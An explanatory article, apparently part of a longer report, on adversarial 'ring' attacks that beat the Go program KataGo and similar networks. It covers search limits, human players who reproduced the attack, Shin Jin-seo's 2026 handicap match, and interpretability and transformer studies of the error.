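The search would first try the move sooner, at 400 visits, if the probability were one in a hundred, and later, at four million, if it were one in ten thousand.

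Trying the move once isn't enough if the network also misjudges the position after it. Suppose the move still looks 0.2 worse than the favourite after every visit. The formula divides the bonus by 1 + n, so the move gets its k-th visit only when

0.001 · √N / k = 0.2, so N = (200k)²

The search tries the saving move for the second time at 160,000 visits and for the third at 360,000. Almost all of the extra visits go to the wrong move, so the search has tried the saving move five times after a million visits, 15 times after ten million, and only 158 times after a billion.

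In a ring position, the saving move may look merely unnecessary, because the network rates KataGo's chance of winning at 99% whether it defends or not. The search gives no reason to defend until it shows that the ring can be captured. To show this, it must follow the opponent's capturing moves, which the network also undervalues because it evaluates the ring as alive. Until a line gets close enough to the capture for the network's estimate to change, every position along it adds another wrong value to the search's average.

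A line with several unpromising moves in a row is particularly hard to find. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) showed that tree search can take extremely long to find good branches that look bad at first. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrected an oversight in the proof and extended it to the selection formula AlphaGo uses.

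Their example is a chain of decisions with two options at each step. The player can stop and take a reward, or continue. The reward for stopping shrinks a little at every step, but a player who continues to the end gets the highest reward of all. The policy gives both options the same probability. For a chain of 20 steps, with the constants they chose, the visits needed at neighbouring steps satisfy

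visits at one step ≥ (visits at the next step / 40)²

If the search needs 16,000 visits at one step to reach the end of the chain, it needs at least 160,000 at the step before and 16 million at the step before that. Orseau and Munos get a lower bound of 2²⁰⁴⁸ visits for the whole chain, although listing every sequence of 20 choices would take only about a million.

This is a single-player worst case designed to defeat the search. A ring doesn't have to behave this way, so the bound can't be used to predict how many visits KataGo needs. But it shows how a search can keep missing a short sequence of plain moves when the early ones look unattractive.

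Even after the search finds the refutation, its evaluation can be slow to correct, because MCTS averages the values from all visits to a move. Suppose the search has visited a losing move 100,000 times, with an average value of 0.9, and every later visit returns −1. The average falls to 0.5 only after another 26,700 visits. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) studied this problem in artificial game trees and found that averaging can greatly increase the computation needed to recover from early mistakes. They also found that the time needed to reach a correct answer grew exponentially with the depth of the critical choices.

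### When more search makes the move worse

Nguyen and Ramanujan built artificial games in which more search leads to worse decisions, even when the search starts from perfect estimates. Their theorem applies only when the constant that controls exploration is extremely large. For a search of 1,000 positions, it would have to be about 8,500, while KataGo's is 1.1. The formulas differ slightly, but not by enough to close that gap. In experiments, they found the effect under a wider range of conditions, but still in artificial games.

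Husna and Müller (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Analysing KataGo*. They tested KataGo on Go endgames that an exact solver can handle, so the right answer doesn't depend on an expert or on KataGo itself. The hardest set has 22 problems in which White, to move, wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58% of them without search and in 74% with 100 visits. As they doubled the search ten times, to 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then began to fall.

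In one of these problems, KataGo never finds the only winning move. After 25,600 visits, almost all further search goes to a losing move. In a related problem, KataGo starts choosing a winning move at about 1,600 visits, but switches to a losing move when it searches longer. It gives the losing moves high values too, so the search has little basis for distinguishing them from winning moves.

The endgames don't involve rings, and their margins are tiny compared with the loss of a large group. Half a point is also easy to misjudge. Still, the endgames show that deeper search can fail in the same way in quite ordinary positions when the network can't distinguish winning moves from losing ones.

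### How much of the improvement is KataGo's

The adversary may win less often against a deeper search for reasons other than KataGo judging rings better. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies from the network without search, and these predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo also becomes less like the opponents that the adversary trained against. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo might also create fewer rings when it searches more deeply.

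The tests on fixed positions avoid these problems, because the ring is already on the board and the adversary plays no further part. They support the claim that search improves KataGo's play. But the win rates probably overstate the improvement, as an experiment with an older adversary suggests. This adversary, which had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, won every game when it used A-MCTS-R, which runs KataGo's full search. It did worse with A-MCTS-S++, which models KataGo without search. At those levels of search, KataGo was still just as beatable by an opponent that could predict its moves.

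At a million visits, even a partial simulation would have helped the adversary, which scored 41 out of 50. Simulating 100 visits corrected its mistake in three of the games it lost, and winning those would have raised its score to 44, or 88%. Simulating 100,000 visits corrected the mistake in five, and winning all five would have raised the score to 46, or 92%.

Wang and colleagues also tried partial simulation in complete games. A slightly earlier adversary, using 128 visits of its own, played KataGo at 8,192 visits, with 48 games for each amount of simulated search. The adversary tended to win more often as it simulated more of KataGo's search, even when it simulated far fewer visits than KataGo used. The increase was uneven, which is unsurprising with so few games.

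Giving the adversary more search, by contrast, did not help it. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more may even have hurt. Predicting KataGo's replies more accurately helped it more than looking further ahead with wrong predictions. Its 72% win rate against KataGo at ten million visits therefore comes from one rather limited attacker, and a better one could well win more.

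### What the extra visits are worth

Search works best when the refutation is short, as it was for the passing trick. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, a post about later attacks on KataGo, one of KataGo's developers says that search fixes another blind spot more easily than the ring problem because that blind spot is only two or three moves deep. Search also helps networks trained against ring attacks. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a retrained adversary beat one of these networks in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

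Searching a suspicious position with 500,000 visits would take a little over a minute at the speed above, and that many visits corrected most of the failures from games at 1,600 visits. This makes it a sensible check for someone analysing a game, but it offers much less protection against an opponent that has trained against deep search, as the five failures at a billion visits show.

KataGo's ordinary settings don't allow enough search for even the quick check. The example file *gtp_example.cfg* limits KataGo to 500 visits per move and cuts that to 40% when its estimated chance of winning is nearly 100%, so that it plays a little faster against people. The file recommends turning this reduction off for controlled matches. In a ring game, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, so the reduction would leave it about 200 visits for the move that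 could save the group.

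## Trying the failure on other programs and with human players

The ring attack would matter less if it worked only for one trained adversary against one program. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the adversary against programs it had never played, and people learned the attack and used it themselves.

### The adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues gave the adversary no further training for these games, a test called zero-shot transfer. Both opponents used their final networks, and Leela Zero searched with up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo with up to 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly the amount of search at which KataGo overtakes the best humans.

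| Opponent | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leela Zero | 8 of 132 | 6.1% | about 3–12% |
| ELF OpenGo | 5 of 142 | 3.5% | about 1–8% |

These rates are low next to the 97% against KataGo, but they are very high for such a weak player. The adversary ranks around 17 kyu. GnuGo, an older program, plays at 10 or 11 kyu on the same server, and Wang and colleagues put Lee Sedol 2,068 Elo points above it. By the usual Elo formula, GnuGo's chance of beating Lee in a single game is

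1 / (1 + 10^(2068/400)) ≈ 1 / 148,000

The adversary is weaker than GnuGo, and its two opponents were probably stronger than Lee, yet it won 13 of 274 games. Elo predictions are unreliable over such a large gap in strength. But even if the adversary's true chance of winning each game were a hundred times higher than Elo predicts, it would have had only about a one-in-six chance of winning at least one of the 274.

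The adversary's search also used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so it planned for moves that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo often didn't make. Even a different version of KataGo can make the attack less effective. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against the strongest KataGo network and another against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. Each did better against the network it had trained on, whatever the amount of search.

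The low win rates could therefore mean either that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo evaluate rings better than KataGo does, or that the adversary rarely manages to build a ring against them. Placing a ring on the board by hand can distinguish between these explanations. Wu did this with Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reported in a forum discussion of the attack that all three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo.

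Wu does not say how many positions were tested or give error rates, so it is hard to compare the programs. But the tests make the first explanation unlikely. Wu thinks that differences in style may make rings easier or harder to set up against a particular program, but that the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. In Wu's view, an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would probably win consistently too. A member of the research team said in the same discussion that modelling the two programs properly would have taken a lot of extra software work and might not have helped.

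### Winning without a computer's help

Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur who had analysed the adversary's games, learned the plan from them and then played it without computer help. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was the strongest bot available on the KGS server at the time and had no connection to the researchers. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, with a 95% interval of 68% to 99.8% for his win rate. A strong amateur would normally expect to lose all 15.

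Pelrine also won after giving the bot handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones at the start. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or program. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move.

The four published examples followed much the same course:

| Opponent | Trap begun by move | Ring surrounded by move | Program resigned at move |
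|---|---:|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| KGS bot, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| KGS bot with nine extra stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

The encirclement doesn't have to be perfect. Leela Zero could still have saved its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it. In the nine-stone game, the wall around the ring had many defects at move 141, and the bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones, but it did neither.

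At move 95 of Pelrine's game against KataGo, closing the ring was KataGo's best move. A program therefore can't protect itself simply by avoiding rings, because that would sometimes mean playing a worse move. KataGo's mistake came later, when it didn't defend the ring when it needed to.

These games rule out the possibility that the adversary won through some peculiar arrangement of stones that happens to upset one network, as the added stones of Lan and colleagues did. A person can't calculate such arrangements during a game. Pelrine was following a plan that one player can explain to another, and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did. That flexibility may be why the plan worked against Leela Zero, where the adversary usually failed, although we can't estimate a win rate from a single published game.

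Other players have since used ring attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, the open-source program Sai, and FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent. A player on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo that had nine extra stones. FineArt is the most worrying case for anyone hoping to protect a program by keeping it private. People learned the attack from games against an open program and used it on a closed one, without seeing its network's outputs or playing it thousands of times.

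The plan still takes skill. The forum post that started the discussion with Wu includes instructions for the attack, but also a warning that readers probably can't carry it out, because Pelrine is a very strong player.

### A novice against the adversary

People with far less skill than a superhuman program can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go novice, won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. They also beat the earlier pass-adversary overwhelmingly.

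One weakness of this comparison is that the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which is a poor model of a novice. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model would have helped much, since the adversary already does badly against some other KataGo checkpoints. They did not test this, but the adversary had the same disadvantage against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo and still won occasionally.

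The novice's wins complete the rock-paper-scissors pattern, and Pelrine's results fit a similar pattern among stronger players. Pelrine beats KataGo, KataGo beats top professionals, and top professionals would beat Pelrine in ordinary games.

### Shin Jin-seo's match in 2026

Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 victory over KataGo in July 2026 was a different kind of win. Shin took Black with a two-stone handicap, and White received only half a point of komi. After the first five hours, Shin had 30 seconds per move. According to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), KataGo could not calculate during Shin's turns. Its own 20 seconds per move still allowed plenty of search, since the gaming card that runs 6,500 visits per second would complete 130,000 in that time.

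*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports that Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, thinks that a strange early move by KataGo unsettled Shin, who played too cautiously and then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre.

Two days later Shin won by 4.5 points. The game lasted 290 moves and almost five hours (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point.

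Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*). He had planned to avoid fights and take secure territory. According to 观察者网, an attack that began at move 80 let him build a large framework between the top edge and the centre, and this framework became territory.

None of the accounts describes a ring attack. The only known weakness that came up involved the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner opening that some programs misplay. Shin chose it in the second game, but according to 羊城晚报 the purpose was to fill a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Morse told Lantz that Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to the opening and made no mistakes in it. This preparation worked without KataGo misjudging anything.

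The scores also look like those of an ordinary handicap game. Shin started each game about 18.5 points ahead and won by 4.5 and 11.5, so KataGo outplayed Shin by about 14 points in one game and 7 in the other. In a ring game, KataGo is usually far ahead and estimates that it is certain to win, then loses the game through one capture. Before the first move of Shin's last game, 观察者网 put Shin's chance of winning at 99%, so an accurate program would have estimated that it was likely to lose.

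Shin may still have benefited from smaller misjudgements that nobody has identified. Someone would have to check the games with deeper search to find out.

The match is weak evidence about the exact distance between Shin and KataGo. Morse says that FineArt wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals, who get one minute per move. If Shin's chance had been 10% in each game, the probability of winning at least two of three would have been

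3 · 0.1² · 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. Shin's chances were therefore probably better than that, and there are good reasons why. Shin is much stronger than the average professional and had much more time.

KataGo's settings may have helped too. KataGo has a handicap mode, which it learned from games between a copy that searches more and one that searches less. In this mode it plays more aggressively, choosing moves that are hard for a weaker opponent to answer. Morse believes the organisers had toned this down. The sponsors want to hold a match every year, and Morse expects them to switch on the handicap mode and let KataGo think during the human's turns next time.

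The loss of only 7 points in the third game is weak evidence that a game without handicap or komi would be close. Morse also raises this possibility, because moving first is worth about 7 points, but doesn't really believe it. A player who starts far ahead can give up points to keep the position simple, as Shin did. In an even game, Shin would have to win points from KataGo.

Some news reports overstated the result. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already beaten it without a handicap. IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026) more accurately describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game with two stones.

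### Ke Jie on senseless play

The Chinese professional Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, was not literally right when he said in August 2026 that playing senselessly beats the top programs. None of the simple strategies that Wang and colleagues tried, such as random moves near the edge, worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move. With the patch against early passing, KataGo resisted them even without search, except that it very occasionally lost to mirror Go.

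Good evidence supports a narrower version of the remark, that play which *looks* senseless can beat a top program. The adversary's bad-looking moves prepare a specific trap, and the attack fails if the trap fails. An onlooker who didn't know about the ring would take the adversary for a hopeless beginner.

Ke's remark may also reflect professionals' experience that programs handle strange positions less well than normal ones. To show this, someone would have to publish games in which a player repeatedly beats a named program with the same plan, at a stated level of search. Pelrine's games meet that standard for rings. Professionals lose most of their games against FineArt even with two extra stones, which suggests that no such plan is in general use.

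### The dispute over the word "superhuman"

The forum post that drew Wu's comments was originally titled "Go has been un-solved". Readers objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, which has never been true of full-size Go. The post's author changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs yet, and the argument shifted to the word "superhuman".

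The case against calling the programs superhuman is that a human can beat them repeatedly, as Pelrine's record shows. A critic replied that a computer had found the winning strategy, using a significant share of the computation that went into KataGo. The post's author compared this to preparation in chess, where a player who studies an opponent with a computer and finds a refutation of a favourite opening gets the credit for the win. Pelrine had to understand a general idea and apply it to new positions, with no list of moves to repeat.

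The critic then imagined an attacker who could query a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen, the Norwegian chess grandmaster, millions of times. If the attacker found a trick that way, it would be unclear who had really beaten Carlsen. The author replied that Carlsen probably has no flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, and that only another very strong player could use the weaknesses that computer analysis would find.

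It is a good answer because it addresses what is odd about KataGo, that a player of novice strength can beat it almost every time. But nobody can run the same experiment on Carlsen. Some of the difference may also come from people learning during a match, which the frozen KataGo can't do, rather than from their understanding the game better.

On the other hand, "superhuman" normally describes how well a program plays against people who are trying to play well, and KataGo clearly meets that standard. Its estimated rating is far above the best human's, and even Shin needed a two-stone handicap to beat it. Morse calls KataGo "100% superhuman". Another participant in the forum discussion called it strongly superhuman "unless exploited by someone who knows its weakness".

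Even in ordinary play, KataGo may not be better than people at everything. Morse thinks Shin read sequences of moves more accurately than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage lies in judging which of several plausible outcomes is better. This is one teacher's impression, but it is consistent with a program that evaluates normal positions very well and can still miss a capture.

A rating can't settle the dispute. By the Elo formula, a score of 14 wins in 15 games puts Pelrine

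400 · log₁₀(14) ≈ 458

points above the KGS bot. If the bot is stronger than Shin, Pelrine would be the best player in the world by a huge margin, which is absurd. The formula assumes that strength is a single quantity, and the ring attack breaks that assumption.

Both sides accept the same results but disagree about whether "superhuman" describes a program's usual performance or means that no human can beat it. The first meaning is closer to normal usage, and Wang and colleagues use it when they call KataGo superhuman and then show how to beat it. It is safe enough for a player choosing a program to review ordinary games. Someone betting on KataGo against an opponent who has studied its losses needs it to be superhuman in the second sense, and the KataGo of 2022 was not.

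## Looking for the cause inside the network

KataGo misjudges rings so regularly that its network has probably learned something specific that causes the error. Wu has proposed what that might be. Other researchers have compared the network's computations for a ring and for a nearly identical position without one, and have tested whether a different type of network makes the same mistake.

### Adding up liberties around a loop

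In convolutional networks like AlphaGo Zero's, each layer computes new values for each point from the previous layer's values at that point and the eight points around it, so information moves only one point per layer. KataGo also pools values across the whole board, which carries information further in one step, but the resulting averages and maxima don't show which liberties belong to which group.

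Wu compares this to a game of telephone. To count a group's liberties, a network could learn to pass partial counts along the connected stones. If a count of three arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own, a count of four continues west. Counts also travel from west to east, and the total at each stone is its own liberties plus the counts that arrive from both sides.

For a row of stones, let a(i) be the number of liberties at stone i, with each liberty counted at only one stone. The count that arrives from the left after t steps is

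L(i, t) = a(i − 1) + L(i − 1, t − 1), starting from L(i, 0) = 0

The count from the right follows the same rule in the other direction. In a row of 12 stones with three liberties, nothing arrives from beyond the ends, so after 11 steps the total at every stone is three and stays three. The method also works for groups that branch.

If the two ends of the row join to form a ring, the counts never reach an end. They keep going round and pick up the same three liberties on every lap. At a stone with no liberty of its own, the totals are:

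| Steps | Row: total | Ring: count from each direction | Ring: total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 24 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 36 | 3 | 9 | 18 |

After 36 steps, a ring that is three moves from capture appears to have 18 liberties. A network with 40 blocks and two convolutions per block can perform 80 such steps. That is enough to go around a ring of 40 stones twice in each direction, which would give four times the true number of liberties.

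The example is simplified. KataGo's input already marks groups with three liberties or fewer, so a counting error should matter most while a ring still has four or more. The network also probably tracks something more complicated than the number of liberties. Wu points out that strong players care about how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, which can be more than the number of liberties if some of those moves need preparation.

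To count correctly on a loop, the network would have to keep track of which stones it has already visited. Wu compares the failure to a common programming mistake, in which a routine explores connected points without recording where it has been. Such a routine works on branching structures but goes wrong on loops. Recording the visited points takes extra memory, and the simpler method gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so there is little pressure during training to replace it. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

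### Cutting the ring without freeing the stones inside

One reader doubted that this was the whole explanation, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supports the hypothesis, because KataGo solves such problems when there is no large loop and fails when there is one.

Wu had also edited many of the misjudged positions to break the loop while leaving the inner group surrounded. This is possible because stones connect along the lines but not diagonally, as an invented example shows:

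```
   closed ring      open at b5
5  . X X X X .      . O X X X .
4  . X O O X .      . X O O X .
3  . X O . X .      . X O . X .
2  . X X X X .      . X X X X .
   a b c d e f      a b c d e f
```

On the right, a white stone has replaced the black stone on b5. Black's stones on b4 and c5 now touch only diagonally, so Black's group no longer forms a loop. White's stones on b5 and c4 also touch only diagonally, so the white group inside still can't get out.

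Breaking the loop in this way removed the misjudgement, whether most of the group's liberties were on the outside or shared with the stones inside. This is good evidence that the loop itself causes the misjudgement, rather than the surrounded stones or the interior liberties. It doesn't show that the network counts liberties several times, because any method that works only on branching groups would fail in the same positions.

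Wu put the probability at more than 70% that a convolutional network and a shortage of examples together explain the problem, even if the details of the account are wrong. Wu also said there was no direct confirmation.

### Eyes that only look false

Wu gave a second account, about eyes, in an interview with the podcast *All Things Go* that Go Magic published in edited form. Players often use a rule of thumb to tell a real eye from a false one. If the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to the eye, it is false, and otherwise it is real. The rule fails for the two-headed dragon, the ring that lives with two false eyes. Wu says people get this wrong at first too, but usually learn it quickly once someone explains it.

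A network that followed this rule would classify a living ring as dead. KataGo classifies dead rings as alive, which would require another error, such as counting one eye several times as the count goes round the loop. Wu has recommended looking for this error before looking for miscounted liberties, because it should be easier to recognise. A group with two or more eyes lives whatever surrounds it, so a network that counts one eye twice should predict with near certainty that the group is safe. Extra liberties have a less definite effect, because a group with many liberties can still be dead if it has no eyes and all its neighbours are alive.

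KataGo's estimates of over 99% fit the eye version slightly better, but they come from games in which it is also far ahead elsewhere on the board. A better test would use a ring that has exactly one eye and is surrounded by living groups. A network that overcounts only liberties should still give such a ring some chance of dying, while one that overcounts eyes should predict with near certainty that it lives. In the same interview, Wu said that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

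### Where the network's calculations diverge

Wang and colleagues looked for the error in the network's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for a position. In KataGo's 40-block network, every layer produces 256 channels, and each channel has one number for every point of the board. They ran the network without search and compared positions that differ by a stone or two, chosen so that the difference makes or breaks a ring but doesn't change the best move or the status of any group.

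They also compared nine checkpoints of the network, spaced roughly evenly through training. The fifth was the strongest network of 2022, which the adversary had beaten. The last two had trained on some ring positions and evaluated some of them more accurately than the earlier ones did.

For a ring from a real game, Wang and colleagues measured how far each checkpoint's activations differed from those of the 2022 network. The activations differed little up to about layer 11. The newest checkpoint then slowly diverged from the others, and the gap became large from around layer 21. When they averaged the numbers within each channel, both checkpoints with ring training separated from the rest after layer 21. The other six stayed close to the 2022 network, so ordinary training over a similar period had not produced the same change. They conclude that the misjudgement probably arises in the later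 layers, perhaps around layer 21.

They then looked at individual channels. In layer 26, two or three channels differed between the 2022 network and the newest checkpoint over the entire board, most clearly two that they label M4 and K15. The same two channels stood out when they ran only the 2022 network and compared a ring with its broken version:

| Positions | Change | Status of the ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
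|---|---|---|---|
| built by hand | two adjacent stones swap colours | dead | strong |
| from a person's game against KataGo | one stone changes colour | dead | strong |
| based on one of the adversary's games | one stone moves by a point | alive | visible but fainter |
| control, from the same game | the last stone played moves | already broken in both | nothing unusual |

Any change to the board alters some activations, so the control used a change that had nothing to do with a ring. The two channels showed no unusual difference there. The pair with the living ring helps rule out another explanation, that M4 and K15 only encode the network's estimate of who is winning, which would also change whenever it misjudged a dead ring. KataGo is winning in both versions of this third pair, and the channels still differ. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is fainter because the group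 is alive anyway, so the false impression of safety matters less.

None of this proves that the two channels cause the mistake. They stand out in layer 26, several layers after the checkpoints begin to differ strongly, so they may only pass on an error made earlier. Wang and colleagues say this too. The differences also fit both of Wu's accounts, since a channel that responds to rings could reflect overcounted liberties, overcounted eyes or something else. The study covers only three pairs with a ring and one control.

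The main gap is that Wang and colleagues observed the channels without changing them. If M4 and K15 cause the network to misjudge the closed ring, giving them their values from the broken ring should correct the error. Wang and colleagues mention these channels as a possible place to intervene in this way.

### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Haoxing Du used this kind of intervention on Leela Zero to find out how its network reads ladders without the ladder input that KataGo has.

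Du used 50 pairs of boards on which Black could continue a ladder. The boards in each pair differed only by one white stone in the ladder's path, which would let White escape. The policy gave the ladder move a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without that stone and 3.4% with it. The network can therefore distinguish the two cases without any search.

Du then ran the network on the board without the extra stone, but replaced some of its activations with those from the board that had it. Researchers call this activation patching. If the replaced numbers carry the result of the ladder, the policy should now behave as if the stone were there. Du measured the effect as

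(log p − log p₀) / (log p₁ − log p₀)

where p₀ is the probability of the ladder move without the stone, p₁ the probability with it, and p the probability after patching. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the full effect of the stone.

Patching a single channel, number 118, in the first five layers gave 79.9%. In terms of probability, this takes the ladder move from 39.7% to

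0.397 · (0.034 / 0.397)^0.799 ≈ 0.056

or about 6%, although the board had not changed. The patch replaced only 5 · 19 · 19 = 1,805 numbers. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

The network also evaluates the ladder very early. In Leela Zero, information can move at most two points per block, so in one of Du's examples the extra stone couldn't affect the ladder move until at least four blocks later. By layer 4, channel 118 differed sharply between the boards with and without the stone.

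The explanation is incomplete even for this simple skill. Du studied only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the network handles each direction separately. Du identified 154 combinations of layer and channel that help produce the signal in channel 118, but together they accounted for only 31.5% of the effect on the ladder move. Du's work therefore shows where the network stores the result of a ladder, but only partly how it calculates that result.

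In the discussion with Wu, Du said the study had not examined the ring attack and that a group working on liberty counting hadn't got very far. Du still thought a rough explanation of the attack was probably not that hard to find. Rings may be harder than ladders, though, because a ladder has a fixed shape and two outcomes, while a ring's status depends on its liberties, its eyes and every group around it.

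### A Go program without convolutions

Every open program known to misjudge rings uses a convolutional network, and the closed ones, such as FineArt, probably do too, so convolution is an obvious possible cause. Members of the research team tried networks whose convolutions covered a larger area, and the problem didn't improve. But they trained those networks on old KataGo games, so the networks may have learned KataGo's errors.

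Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran a better test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer and trained the new network from scratch through self-play. A transformer uses attention, which lets each part of the input, here a two-by-two square of points, draw information directly from every other part within a single layer. The two sides of a ring can therefore exchange information without passing it along the stones. Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not do better, and that nobody Wu knew had tried one in Go.

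The final network had 16 layers and took 563 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues estimate its rating at 3,863 Elo with 32,768 visits per move, just below the highest rating any human has reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the team's page of annotated games, shows that it beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, by 12 points and then lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, who played the Flying Dagger opening. The transformer had not trained on the variations that Wu added for KataGo, and it misplayed them. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a second game, which the transformer won by four points.

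The original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78% of its games with the transformer at 65,536 visits. It still won by capturing rings, usually on very crowded boards.

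*Vision transformer* describes a game in which the transformer captured the group inside its ring at move 255, which would normally save the ring. The adversary then built another group in the empty space. By move 283 the ring was lost, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits without a computer's help. Tseng and colleagues report that this was easier than repeating the attacks on the newer KataGo networks, which had trained on ring positions.

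A position on an 11×11 board shows the error most directly. Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9%, averaged over ten trials. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. More search also reduced the error in this position, and at 2,048 visits the estimate was only 6.5% with the ring intact.

### How much the transformer result rules out

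The adversary reached its 78% win rate only after extra training that used about 73% as much computation as the transformer's entire training, and the transformer was trained far less than KataGo. The wins by the original adversary and by Pelrine are better evidence that the weakness is the same, because they didn't require training a new attacker against the transformer.

For comparison, Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network by a similar procedure. It was about as strong as an earlier, eight-layer version of the transformer. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so its attack was not specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger, but the convolutional one became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more resistant.

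Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that a network can misjudge rings without convolution, but Wu's account of how convolutional networks go wrong could still be correct, because a transformer might learn a different shortcut that fails in the same positions. Attention makes it easier to compare distant stones, but it doesn't strengthen the training signal for judging rare shapes correctly.

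Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer might do better. They doubt that a few more layers would be enough, because 16 layers should be less of a limitation on smaller boards, yet the adversary still won on 13×13 boards and the network got the 11×11 position wrong. The transformer and KataGo still have much in common, including the input features and, above all, training by self-play.

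### Combining convolution and attention

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks. Its attention works on single points instead of two-by-two squares. For the full-size board, the paper compares a version with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks against a network with ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players, so the difference in their results should come mainly from the design.

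Ju and colleagues tested the networks on 24 of the published games between the adversary and KataGo. Each network predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the researchers measured the average squared error. A confident wrong prediction gives a squared error of (1 − (−1))² = 4, and an undecided prediction of 0 gives 1.

| Test | Convolution only | Mixed |
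|---|---:|---:|
| Squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

An error of 1.07 is still large, because a network that output 0 everywhere would have an error of about 1. The same average could come from a network that evaluates most rings correctly but is confidently wrong about roughly a quarter of them, which would fit its losses.

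Ju and colleagues had each network play the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings, all of which already had a ring on the board. The margin of error for each network's 720 games is about three percentage points, but this assumes that games from the same opening are independent. With only 24 openings, the result could be quite different for other kinds of rings.

Ju and colleagues used probing for the ladder test. They froze each network and trained a small extra output to predict whether a ladder would succeed. The mixed network's higher score shows that more information about the ladder was available inside it. Unlike Du's patching, probing doesn't show that the network uses this information to choose its moves.

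The mixed network was also the stronger player, winning 60.9% of its games against a set of early KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional one. Some of its advantage against the adversary may therefore come from playing better in general, although the ownership predictions show that it also judged the rings better.

ResTNet is the clearest evidence that a network's design affects how well it judges rings. The ResTNet results are compatible with those of Tseng and colleagues, who gave an adversary time to find the transformer's weaknesses. Ju and colleagues tested ResTNet with an adversary trained against KataGo and report no attempt to retrain it against ResTNet. An adversary that learned ResTNet's replies might win much more often.

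The convolutional network learned from human games and still misjudged most of the rings, so a network can develop the error without self-play. Large rings are rare in human games as well.

### KataGo's own transformers

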